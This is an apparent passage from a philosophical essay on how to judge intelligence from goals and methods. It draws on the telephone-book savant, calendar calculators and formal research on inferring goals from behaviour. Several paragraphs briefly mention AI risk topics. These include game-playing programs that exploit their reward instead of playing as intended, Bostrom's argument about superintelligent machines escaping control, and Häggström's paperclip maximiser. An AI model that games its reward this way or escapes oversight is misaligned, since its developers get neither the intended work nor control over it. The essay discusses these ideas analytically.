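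Success in life also depends on money, luck and other people. Kim Peek's father helped him with many of his basic daily needs. Without that help, Peek would have dealt with his environment much less effectively, but it would be strange to say that losing it made him less intelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the related point that humans can achieve their goals in only a small range of environments, and would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They are discussing how to assess AI systems, and they call it anthropocentric to insist on success at the tasks and in the places that humans happen to favour. We can make a similar mistake when we assess other people. An autistic man who cannot concentrate in a noisy open-plan office might do very well in an archive, so if we observe him only in the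 office, we learn only how he copes there.

### What a maker intended

Machines don't reproduce, so they have no adaptive problems, and Cosmides and Tooby would therefore judge a machine by whatever function someone specifies for it. Alternatively, one could follow the biologist Richard Dawkins, treat machines as extensions of their makers, and ask how well they serve people's evolved goals. Cosmides and Tooby also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "derived intentionality", which is that a machine gets its goal-directedness from its maker's goals.

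An advantage of this standard is that people can often look up the answer. A directory-enquiries computer stores millions of names and numbers, and nobody finds its goal odd, because the company built it to give callers the numbers they wanted. The man may seem puzzling even if he has memorized the same list.

But a machine can end up pursuing something its maker never wanted. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, describes programs that learn to play video games by collecting a numerical reward. They often find a trick that earns the reward without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. Such a program is hopeless at what the developers had in mind, but it may be superb at earning the reward they gave it. So even with machines, we have to decide whether to judge them by the intended goal or by the one that guides their behaviour.

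A person has no maker in the ordinary sense. We could treat natural selection as the maker, but that would bring back the ancestral standard. Dennett made this comparison in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and concluded that human purposes are derived too, which Cosmides and Tooby don't mention. He imagined someone who wants to sleep for centuries and builds a robot to protect their body in the meantime. The robot has to make its own decisions, and in time it may take up projects that don't benefit its owner. Dennett, following Dawkins, thought that we are related to our genes in much the same way. If so, the phone-book man is like a robot that has taken up its own projects. The owner might object to those projects, but they would be no reason to think the robot had become less intelligent.

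### Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

One might still feel that an intelligent person would eventually ask whether a telephone book is worth all this time. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, from *general intelligence*, the kind humans have, which also includes the ability to reflect on the goal and revise it.

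Müller and Cannon developed the distinction to criticize a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument combines a prediction that machines will become far more intelligent than we are, and escape our control, with Bostrom's thesis that such machines could have any goal. They think the prediction concerns general intelligence, while the thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence. To show that general intelligence is different, they argue that a person who had grown up with a goal as bizarre as counting sand grains could think about that goal and change it.

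They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that winning is not the point and let the child win. If the phone-book man can never reconsider his goal in this way, he resembles an excellent foot soldier.

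The mathematician Olle Häggström defends Bostrom in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that all intelligence is instrumental, including the ability to reflect on goals. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and which considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Keeping its present goal will nearly always produce more paperclips, so it will switch only in unusual situations. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the ecosystem goal, and promise a huge number of paperclips if it does. The first machine would then switch because doing so would result in more paperclips.

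Müller and Cannon's general fits Häggström's account quite well, since she gives up the battle for the sake of the war. Häggström also doubts that our readiness to change goals shows superior intelligence, and suggests it may come from confusion about what we want.

Dung adds that knowing what one ought to do is different from wanting to do it, so a machine could write excellent papers on ethics and still turn everything into paperclips. Häggström allows that intelligence might bring good goals with it if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He is sceptical that all of this holds. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, but only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards a necessary link between moral judgement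 and motivation. Even if such moral truths exist, learning a telephone book is hardly immoral, so condemning it would also require objective truths about which harmless pursuits are worth a lifetime's effort.

Most of this debate concerns agents with a single final goal, but the phone-book man apparently has several. He can question his pursuit of the directory by asking how much sleep, food and company he gives up for it, without taking a point of view outside all his goals. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. Bostrom's defenders can accept this kind of reflection as instrumental intelligence, because an agent with several goals has to divide its time among them. So if the man wants these other things and never notices what he is giving up, both sides can count that against his intelligence, and they would disagree only about a man who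 wants nothing but the directory.

The savant may also see that his goal is a poor one and be unable to stop pursuing it. Häggström dismisses the idea of a machine that revises its goals and then fails to act on the new ones, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. But people often change their goals and fail to act on the new ones. If the man says that he would rather be out with his sister, and then reaches for the directory again, he has judged his goals well enough but lacks self-control. Anyone assessing his intelligence should therefore ask him what he would choose, or offer him other things he enjoys, before treating his devotion to the directory as a failure to think.

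### The visitor from another planet, one change at a time

Cosmides and Tooby change three things when they turn the man into a visitor whose route home is hidden in the telephone book. His memorizing now helps to solve an adaptive problem, it serves something else he wants, and we can understand why he does it. They explain the improvement by saying that returning home is "an intelligible adaptive problem", which combines the first and third changes. Further cases help to separate the three.

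| Who memorizes the book | Helps with an adaptive problem | Serves another goal of his | Easy for us to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone-book man | No | No | No |
| The visitor who knows about the route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A memory contestant | No | No | Yes |
| A spy | No | Yes | Only once we know his job |
| A visitor who doesn't know about the route | Yes | No | No |

The contestant trains for an event with no prize and no audience, only because he likes reciting more entries than he did last year. (A cash prize would serve his other goals and invalidate the comparison.) He is much less puzzling than the phone-book man because we have all heard of people like him, though he gains no more from the book. If he also seems more intelligent to us, that is because we recognize his hobby.

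The spy's employers use the directory as the key to a code, and he cannot carry a copy across the border. He has no children or close relatives, and the mission will probably kill him, so learning the book does nothing for his reproduction. Learning it is still intelligent if he has no better way to keep the key. Neighbours who hear him muttering numbers may think him as odd as the phone-book man, but they would judge the same behaviour differently if they knew what the numbers were for.

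Cosmides and Tooby might object that loyalty to a group helped our ancestors, so the spy's goal is ancestral too. That may be true, but then it is hard to think of any human goal without such a connection. The phone-book man could be seeking the satisfaction of mastering something, which probably also helped our ancestors.

The last visitor doesn't know that the book contains his route. He memorizes it because he likes lists, and back on his ship, the computer finds the coordinates in his memory and takes him home. His memorizing has solved an adaptive problem, but he was lucky, and few people would call him more intelligent for it. But if his species had been hiding directions in lists for thousands of generations, and those who felt an urge to learn lists had got home and had families, the urge would work like the tick's response to butyric acid. On Cosmides and Tooby's definition, the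 system behind the urge would be intelligent, even if the visitor didn't know what it was for.

The spy therefore seems the most instructive of these cases. He gets credit and the lucky visitor doesn't, even though only the lucky visitor gains any adaptive benefit. The hidden route seems to raise our opinion of the original visitor mostly because he is memorizing *in order to* get home.

Even so, memorizing the book may be a bad plan. If he knows that the coordinates are in it, he could tear out the page or take the whole book. Learning a million telephone numbers to get a dozen of them would be a very poor way to reach a sensible goal.

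### Whether people judge the plan or the result

In *Plans or Outcomes* (2021), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues found in three experiments that people distinguish between a good plan and a good result. Participants watched agents search a maze for a hidden goal and rated how intelligent each one was. In such a task, an agent can choose sensibly and hit a dead end, or choose foolishly and go straight to the goal. The researchers compared the ratings with two models, one that scored agents on how well they had done by the time they reached the goal and one that scored them on how closely their moves matched those of an ideal planner.

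The participants used both kinds of evidence. They also judged agents by their planning when they couldn't see the outcome. How much weight participants gave to each was related to their capacity for cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of checking a tempting first answer. Kryven and colleagues conclude that people judge by plans when they have enough context and mental effort to spare, and otherwise rely on outcomes. In her doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence*, Kryven (2018) had similarly found that most people credited efficient searching, while a minority credited the outcome. Poor planners were more likely to go by the outcome.

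The observers in these experiments knew what the agent was looking for. Without that knowledge, they could not have told a good move from a bad one. Someone watching the phone-book man lacks that knowledge and sees only the outcome, which is that he has memorized numbers nobody needs. The news about the hidden route supplies the missing context. This would explain, without appealing to adaptive problems, why the visitor seems more intelligent. The maze experiments don't test this explanation, because finding the goal of a maze is an ordinary thing to want. A researcher could show two groups the same path through a maze, and tell one that the agent is looking for food and the other that it is looking for a tile with a seven on it. If the second group gave lower ratings, people would be judging the agent by its goal as well as its planning.

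Observers may also judge intelligence by how a person seems to think. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports studies in which people rated slow, deliberate reasoners as more intelligent than intuitive ones, even when both were right 95 per cent of the time. A savant who answers at once might be rated less intelligent for that alone. Kryven remarks in the introduction to her thesis that rote memorization is less intelligent than adapting to new situations. An observer who shared that view would doubt the phone-book man's intelligence even if he had a good reason for learning the book.

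All these ratings are evidence of how people use the word "intelligent", which matters for Carnap's test of similarity to ordinary use, but they can't show that people are right to use it that way.

### Who finds the goal odd

The case of the memory contestant suggests that a goal may seem odd mainly because it is unfamiliar. Straus doesn't discuss the phone-book case, but he makes a similar criticism of how people talk about savants. Some autistic people learn train timetables as thoroughly as others learn piano music, yet nobody speaks of a New Jersey Transit savant. Straus sees no natural reason to value the music more. He thinks it ranks higher because non-autistic people care about it, and perhaps because there is money in it. In his view, the pleasure people get from such interests may be enough to justify them.

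Cosmides and Tooby could answer that by an odd goal they mean one unconnected to any ancestral problem, regardless of taste. But many respectable goals are odd in that sense. Our ancestors never had to prove theorems or play Mozart sonatas, yet few people doubt that a mathematician is behaving intelligently. Straus mentions a pianist, known in the psychological literature as S, whose IQ two psychologists measured at 67 and who usually practised six to nine hours a day. Some observers have worried that savants practise obsessively, but Straus replies that all good musicians practise hard and most enjoy it. Anyone who considers six hours at a piano dedication but six hours with a directory a symptom needs to explain the difference, beyond the fact that other people like listening to the piano.

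This criticism works less well against the complaint that the man neglects his other goals. Straus himself cites a brief 1995 case report by Richard Barnes and Stephen Earnshaw, who found that a savant's social skills and language improved dramatically when the savant had to give up art. He treats the report as an example of psychologists seeing a skill only as a symptom. It is a single case and proves little, but if Barnes and Earnshaw were right, drawing had held back the savant's social skills and language, however highly anyone valued the pictures. Whether the savant had made a poor choice still depends on whether the savant would rather have talked more or drawn more, and we can't learn that from an improvement in conversation.

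## Excluding goals invented to fit the behaviour

Pinker asked whether a toadstool is brilliant because it is so good at staying exactly where it is. As Cosmides and Tooby report, he was arguing that a judge has to specify a goal before deciding whether something is intelligent. But that requirement alone doesn't rule out the toadstool, because if its goal is to stay where it is, it always succeeds.

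We can invent a goal in the same way for almost anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we could credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees succeeds completely if that was its goal. Likewise, if a judge infers the phone-book man's goal from his behaviour and then scores that behaviour against it, the man can't fail. The judge needs a way to tell a goal the man really has, even a worthless one, from one the judge has made up.

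### A goal for every policy

Suppose a man opens his umbrella when it is dry and closes it when it rains. This is his policy, the complete rule for what he does in every situation. We can represent a goal for him with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number: 0 for "open when dry" and "closed when raining", and -1 for the other two combinations. His total stays at 0 however long he lives. Nobody can beat him, because no reward is higher than 0, and anyone who uses an umbrella in the normal way loses a point every time.

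*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves in one line that a goal can be invented to fit any policy in any environment. The invented reward is 0 for every action the policy might take and -1 for every other action. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only one that gets a perfect score. A simpler method is to give every action 0, so that every policy gets a perfect score.

A judge can invent beliefs as well as goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that every system has at least one description in terms of a goal and beliefs, though the description may be trivial. The beliefs don't have to be true, so a judge could say that the phone-book man wrongly believes the directory contains the route to his home planet. Under that description he is trying to get home, just like the visitor, and Cosmides and Tooby's sketch doesn't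 rule this out.

### Four explanations of the same evenings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how far an observer can work out what people want from what they do. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Different combinations of the two can produce exactly the same behaviour.

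For example, suppose that on some evenings the phone-book man is alone and can either memorize or rest, and on others his sister visits and he can either memorize or talk to her. He memorizes every time. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Alone: memorize | Alone: rest | Sister there: memorize | Sister there: talk | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with an odd goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
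| Incompetent, with an ordinary goal | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | Picks up the book whatever the rewards |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Picks up the book whatever the rewards |
| Perverse | -1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |

The skilled man deserves some credit for intelligence. The incompetent man wants to talk to his sister but keeps failing, which counts against him. A man with no goal can't be scored. The perverse man hates the directory and reliably does what he hates.

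Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy if we are free to choose the planner, so the incompetent man's row could contain any numbers. Watching him for longer wouldn't narrow them down, because the proof holds even if the observer already knows what he would do in every possible situation.

We can't exclude invented goals just by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any explanation of the man's policy has to contain enough information to generate that policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. But turning the policy into a trivial explanation, such as "he gets 1 for whatever he does", takes only a few more instructions. The skilled, goalless and perverse explanations are all of this kind, and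 Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such explanations are always among the simplest available. They also prove that reversing both the rewards and the planner barely changes the length, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the man loves the directory or perversely sticks to something he hates.

These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language so that a favourite explanation took up a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the trivial ones, because it would have to describe human irrationality in detail, including why seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this but don't prove it. Even if they are wrong, the accepted explanation would at best be as simple as the trivial ones.

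People do often agree about what someone wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might do this because she wants his money and thinks her cards will win, or because she wants to seduce him by letting him win and has guessed from his confidence that his cards are even better. We could find out more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that her actions roughly serve her goals. The proposals below make that kind of assumption precise in different ways.

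### Changing the means when something gets in the way

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers it, they press against the card and never go round the edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds another way to reach her. James took pursuing a fixed end by varying means as a mark of a mind. Pinker similarly says that overcoming obstacles implies an ability to shift to a different plan. In *So How Does the Mind Work* (2005), he also suggests defining intelligence as deriving new accurate beliefs from old ones in pursuit of a goal, so the new plan should come from reasoning.

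The toadstool does badly on this test. If we replant it a yard away, it does nothing to get back. Saying that its goal was to stay wherever it happened to be doesn't help, because then nothing we do to it could count as an obstacle. If we tip a growing toadstool on its side, it bends its stem until the cap is level again. "Keeping the cap level" is therefore a better candidate for its goal than "staying put", although the toadstool has only one way of doing it.

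Cosmides and Tooby don't say what obstacles the savant overcomes. He would pass the test if he borrowed a neighbour's copy when he found a page missing, or started writing the numbers down when noise stopped him reciting them aloud.

Some researchers require more than a second plan. *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers whether a system would behave differently if the world worked differently. A rock in a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a system to change its behaviour when its actions start to have different results, which excludes thermostats and anything that reaches an outcome purely by accident. If we replaced the heater with a fan, the thermostat would still turn the fan on in a cold room. We could test the man in this way by giving him a directory with its entries in random order, so that the alphabet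 no longer helps him remember them, and seeing whether he tries another method.

This restriction still admits trivial goals if the judge can choose the goal afterwards. The man's policy includes borrowing a neighbour's copy when a page is missing, and we can give that a reward of 0 like everything else he does. Abel and colleagues add that we have to decide what counts as adapting. One observer may see the borrowing as a new plan, while another sees a fixed rule with one instruction for complete books and one for damaged books. Before tearing out the page, a judge should therefore name the goal and say what would count as a different means.

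### Whether a goal predicts better than a mechanism

Dennett proposed that we can justifiably treat something as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict it. We could instead predict it from its physical workings. Newton's laws exactly predict the path of a falling stone, and saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain that path. Dennett thought a thermostat was the simplest artefact we could reasonably describe as having a goal. Saying "it wants to keep the room at the right temperature" is about as simple as saying "it heats the room when the temperature is too low".

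Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and asked whether its path more likely came from an agent or a device. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and usually took a best step towards it. A device chose each move only from its previous move and what was in front of it. There are more than 100 trillion such devices, not counting those that make random errors. Orseau and colleagues gave agents and devices equal odds at the start, then used Bayes' rule to update the odds from the path.

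When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one that it was a device. A random path also looked more like a device, with a probability of 92 per cent. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were nearly 1,000 to one that it was an agent. On another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum 36, but the method still classified it as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach. The method can therefore recognize a goal even when something pursues it inefficiently.

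The triangle also followed the walls on one run. Orseau and colleagues classified it as a device because a simple rule about turning at walls predicts its path well, though they admit that it is tempting to say it wanted to avoid the walls. But the four goals they allowed included neither "avoid walls" nor "do exactly what this triangle did". They kept the list short to exclude trivial goals. They also discuss allowing every goal that a computer program could describe, but warn that under one way of weighting the programs, everything might look like an agent. They suggest correcting this by penalizing the length of a goal's description twice as heavily.

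The toadstool is clearly a device by this standard. "It has no way of moving" predicts that it will stay where it is and that it won't come back if we move it. The phone-book man's behaviour could be explained by "he wants to know every number in the book" or by "when he sees a telephone book, he reads the next line". Both predict an evening of reading, but they differ when he reaches a page he already knows perfectly, because a man who wants to know every number has a reason to skip it. Cosmides and Tooby don't say what he does then, so on their evidence he is in much the same position as the thermostat.

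### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. They choose a possible goal and work out how something with that goal would behave at each level of success if it were otherwise as random as possible. They then find the level that best predicts the actual behaviour and compare its predictions with blind guessing.

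In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse then gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The natural logarithm of the probability this model gives to the mouse's actual choice averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about -0.50. Guessing at random averages ln 0.5, or about -0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

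A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a goal involving cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and explain how to give such a mouse a negative score. But the version of the measure they use gives the skilled phone-book man the same score as one who always answers wrongly.

The highest possible score for a single decision is the natural logarithm of the number of options. The toadstool has only one option, so it scores log 1, or 0, for staying put. It could score higher only if we wrongly counted walking away as an option. If the phone-book man has ten ways to spend an evening and always memorizes, he can score up to 2.30 for increasing the number of entries he knows. If he has nothing else to do, memorizing is much weaker evidence of what he wants.

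The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. In an experiment on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to as many as four. Perfect performance then received a lower score, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. So we would learn less about the phone-book man from his success at "spending the evening with something printed" than from his success at learning the directory.

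MacDermott and colleagues warn that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the goal can be about its own actions. They avoid this by considering only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. This excludes the goal of doing whatever one does, but it still allows some silly goals. For example, if the man always sits down to memorize, and would otherwise have gone out, he scores as high for the goal of warming his chair as for the goal of memorizing.

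Another option they mention is to penalize complicated goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule this out, because it depends on choosing the goal and the planner together. If we assume that the man mostly does what gets him what he wants, a short goal that predicts a long and varied record can score better than a list of everything he did. However, the penalty doesn't exclude invented goals that are also short, such as "warm the chair".

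An end is also hard to separate from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices can affect one thing only through another, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. If the man can learn numbers only by reading pages, he will score at least as high for reading pages as for knowing the numbers, even if he cares only about the numbers.

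*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) keeps Dennett's idea but also looks at a system's internal workings. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goals objectively. They imagine replacing the mouse with a stone, which can't move and so does as well as any cheese-loving stone could. They concede that MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure gives 0 to anything that cannot affect the outcome, may already avoid this problem. Their more serious objection is that a goal can be more or less specific. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits the mouse, not a property of the mouse alone. That is a good reason not to claim to have found *the* goal, but we can still compare a few clearly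 stated goals.

More recent work puts greater weight on changing the surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a goal square on a grid. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. When they put a locked door in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key on 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. If they had watched only the runs with a door, they might have concluded that the model fetched the key only to get through the door. Arghal and colleagues also warn that an agent that has a goal may still fail because it lacks the ability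 to reach it.

### Taking away the book

We can test the phone-book man in a similar way. The table gives predictions for some of the explanations, assuming he is reasonably good at getting what he wants except where noted.

| Change | He wants to know people's current numbers | He wants to master this particular book | The sight of the book sets off a habit | He wants company but is bad at arranging it |
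|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the book | Looks for the numbers elsewhere | Looks for that copy, or practises from memory | Stops | Is no more distressed than by losing any other pastime |
| Supply a new edition | Learns the entries that have changed | Ignores it | Reads it, including entries he knows | Shows no particular interest |
| Bring a friend who starts a conversation | Returns to the book when he can | Returns to the book when he can | Carries on reading if the book is in sight | Puts the book down |

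The new edition is the most useful of these tests because it distinguishes two goals that look the same when there is only one book. A fresh piece of cheese serves the same purpose for Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse. Removing the book is less informative than it seems, because an autistic man who suddenly loses something he uses every day may be too upset to look for another copy, and we could mistake his distress for the lack of a plan. Giving him a copy with one page missing would be kinder and probably more revealing.

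To find out whether he is incompetent at getting company, we need to know what he can do when asked. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first estimates a system's abilities and then looks at how willing it is to use them. If the phone-book man can ring his sister and invite her over when asked, but never does it otherwise, lack of ability is a poor explanation for his solitary evenings. He may prefer the book, or he may lack the self-control to put it down.

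Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to all of this. If the man ignores the new edition, someone who thinks he wants current numbers can reply that he didn't realize any had changed. Some reply of this sort will always be available, but we can test this one by showing him that his sister's number is different in the new book and seeing whether he starts checking the others.

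## Finding out how the savant produces the answers

Suppose these tests show that the phone-book man wants to know people's numbers, and that he gives the right one whenever somebody asks. A website with a search box also gives the right number, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent. A judge has to consider how each one produces the answers in order to give the man more credit than the website, or less credit than someone who works out the same answers.

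### Drill, training and a machine with every answer ready

Gilbert Ryle explained in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) why correct performance might not be enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either intelligent. Ryle thought an intelligent agent applies standards to what it is doing, while the clock and the seal only meet them. He said people build up habits by drill and intelligent abilities by training. Someone acting from habit does the same thing each time, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footing, looks out for trouble and learns from each step how to take the next.

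The phone-book man could pass Ryle's test even though learning a directory by repetition sounds like drill. He could do so by noticing a misprint, or by going back over two entries he tends to confuse. He wouldn't have to explain his method. Ryle describes a boy who picks up chess by watching others and makes only permitted moves without ever having heard or read the rules.

Ned Block argued in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it, so behaviour alone can't show intelligence, however good it is. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the second sentence. When the tester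 replies, it finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It looks up every reply in this stored list, called a lookup table, and never works anything out. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

The main reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to say at each point, there would be 1,000 to the power of 30, or 10 to the power of 90, possible conversations of 30 sentences. The observable universe contains about 10 to the power of 80 atoms. Daniel Dennett and others have argued that any real machine that passed a long enough test would therefore have to compose its replies, so passing would be good evidence of intelligence. Block accepted that his machine was physically impossible. He needed it only to be conceivable, because he was arguing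 about what intelligence is. I see no conflict between the two positions, because passing the test could be good evidence of intelligence even if intelligence is more than the ability to pass.

The reply doesn't support the phone-book man's claim to intelligence, because it depends on the table being very large, and a telephone directory fits in one volume. He could give every number correctly without composing any answers. That hardly makes him stupid, since everyone recalls their own number rather than working it out. But his correct answers are evidence of memory, and a judge who wants evidence of something else needs a different task.

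### A list with no rule and a calendar full of them

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of ten million possible seven-digit numbers takes about 23.25 bits, so a directory of 100,000 unrelated numbers takes about 2.3 million, not counting the names. If the numbers are random, almost certainly no rule would shorten the list much, since fewer than one in 500 such lists has a description even ten bits shorter. Even a genius would have to store nearly all of it, so it would be unfair to mark the phone-book man down for failing to calculate.

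A few facts also generate the calendar's long list of dates, all 146,097 of them in 400 years. A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and either has a leap day or doesn't, which makes 14 possible layouts. Because 146,097 days are exactly 20,871 weeks, the calendar repeats every 400 years.

Take 31 July 1914. Someone who remembers that Archduke Franz Ferdinand died on Sunday 28 June 1914 can work out the weekday. There are two days left in June and 31 in July, so the date is 33 days later. Dividing 33 by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, and five days after a Sunday is a Friday. There are shortcuts too. A stretch of 28 years normally contains exactly 1,461 weeks, so 31 July was also a Friday in 1942, 1970, 1998 and 2026. (The shortcut fails across a year such as 1900 or 2100, which has no leap day.)

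This person has derived a new accurate belief from old ones, which Pinker suggests as a definition of intelligence. Someone who had memorized the page for July 1914 would also say "Friday", but without deriving anything. Calendar savants are therefore more useful than directory savants for finding out whether method matters, because they can either derive the answer or recall it.

### The case for rote memory

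Psychologists call savants who can name the day of the week for a given date "calendar calculators". Heavey (1997), who reviewed the research in a doctoral thesis, uses the name only for convenience, since it seems to imply that they calculate.

Some calendar savants probably memorise their answers. In 1965 Rubin and Monaghan described a savant, blind from birth, who had never had a braille calendar. Her range was only five years, or about 1,826 dates. She practised whenever she had a spare moment, answered instantly and could say what had happened on each date. Heavey concludes that she had learned all the dates by heart. If so, her answers are no better evidence of reasoning than the phone-book man's.

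William Horwitz and colleagues, in papers of 1965 and 1969, also proposed that the twins George and Charles relied on rote memory, and called their feat "not creative, but rote". Charles could do little beyond the twentieth century, but George's range approached 40,000 years. At six, George had spent hours over an almanac containing a perpetual calendar, a table that matches years to the 14 layouts. They suggested that he had memorized 400 years and worked out other dates by subtracting multiples of 400 from the year.

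Rote memory is only half of that explanation. No almanac prints a calendar for the year 30,000, and a man who answers by finding an equivalent year is using a rule, even if he then recalls the answer from a memorized list. He deserves some credit for the rule, unless somebody taught it to him as a trick.

A. L. Hill made a more careful case in 1975 by timing a savant, B., on dates spread over 23 years. If B. had been counting from one remembered date in each year, he should have answered faster for dates close to it, but his times were much the same for every month. Hill concluded that B. had learned the calendar as teenagers learn sports statistics, by concentrating on it for long periods. The even times count against counting from a fixed date, but B. could also have known the 14 calendar layouts and which years each one fits, which would let him find a day in March as quickly as one in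 October.

### Response times for near and distant dates

Neil O'Connor and Beate Hermelin carried out the first group study in 1984. They asked eight savants to name the weekdays of dates between 1963 and 1993. The further a date was from the day of testing, in either direction, the longer the savants took and the more mistakes they made. Heavey thinks this suggests savants don't recall the answers from a memorized list, because if they had memorized both years, 1973 should be no harder to retrieve than 1983.

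One answer is that people forget what they seldom use. A savant who looks at this year's calendar every morning may rarely think about 1973. Future dates are harder to explain this way, since nobody had yet printed ordinary calendars for most of them, but a perpetual calendar would have covered those years.

A man who certainly can calculate shows a similar pattern. Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, studied YV, a non-autistic man with postgraduate training in mathematics and computer science. He can correctly name the weekday for up to 93 dates in a minute, and he can explain his method, which takes an average of four additions and three divisions per date. During a brain scan, he judged whether statements such as "07-Feb-1972 is a Monday" were true. He was right 97 per cent of the time for dates within a few decades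 of the present, but 77 per cent of the time for dates before 1801 or after 2199. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. He was also slower on the distant dates.

The scans suggested that YV used different methods for near and distant dates. For near dates, the most heavily connected regions included parts of the temporal lobe involved in memory. For distant dates, they were mainly towards the front of the brain, in areas that support effortful processing. Minati and Sigala infer that YV recalls much of what he has practised and works harder on the rest. If savants do the same, a particular savant may remember some answers and calculate others. It also wouldn't make sense to say that YV becomes less intelligent as he gets to know a decade better and relies more on memory.

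### Using the pattern of the calendar

Hermelin and O'Connor's 1986 experiments, again with eight savants, are more informative because one of them compared the effect of a year's distance with that of the 28-year pattern. In 1984, Hermelin and O'Connor tested the savants on dates in 1956 and 2012, which are each 28 years away and have the same layout as 1984. They also tested dates in 1966 and 2002, which are nearer but have different layouts. Heavey reports that the savants were faster for 1966 than for 1956, as one would expect if familiarity was what mattered, but faster for 2012 than for 2002.

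A memorized list would not easily explain the second result. The savants seem to have relied on familiarity for past dates and on the pattern for future dates, which they had practiced less. This is the best evidence in the calendar studies for something like Ryle's intelligent performance, since the savants appear to have varied their method to suit the question. It also fits Pinker's definition, because they used what they knew about one year to reach a belief about another.

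Another of the 1986 experiments used pairs of months that start on the same weekday, such as March and November. Six of the eight savants were significantly faster on the second date of a matching pair than on the first. With other pairs, some were slower on the second date. This is weaker evidence because, as Heavey describes the design, both dates in a matching pair fell on the same weekday, so part of the gain may have come from giving the same answer twice.

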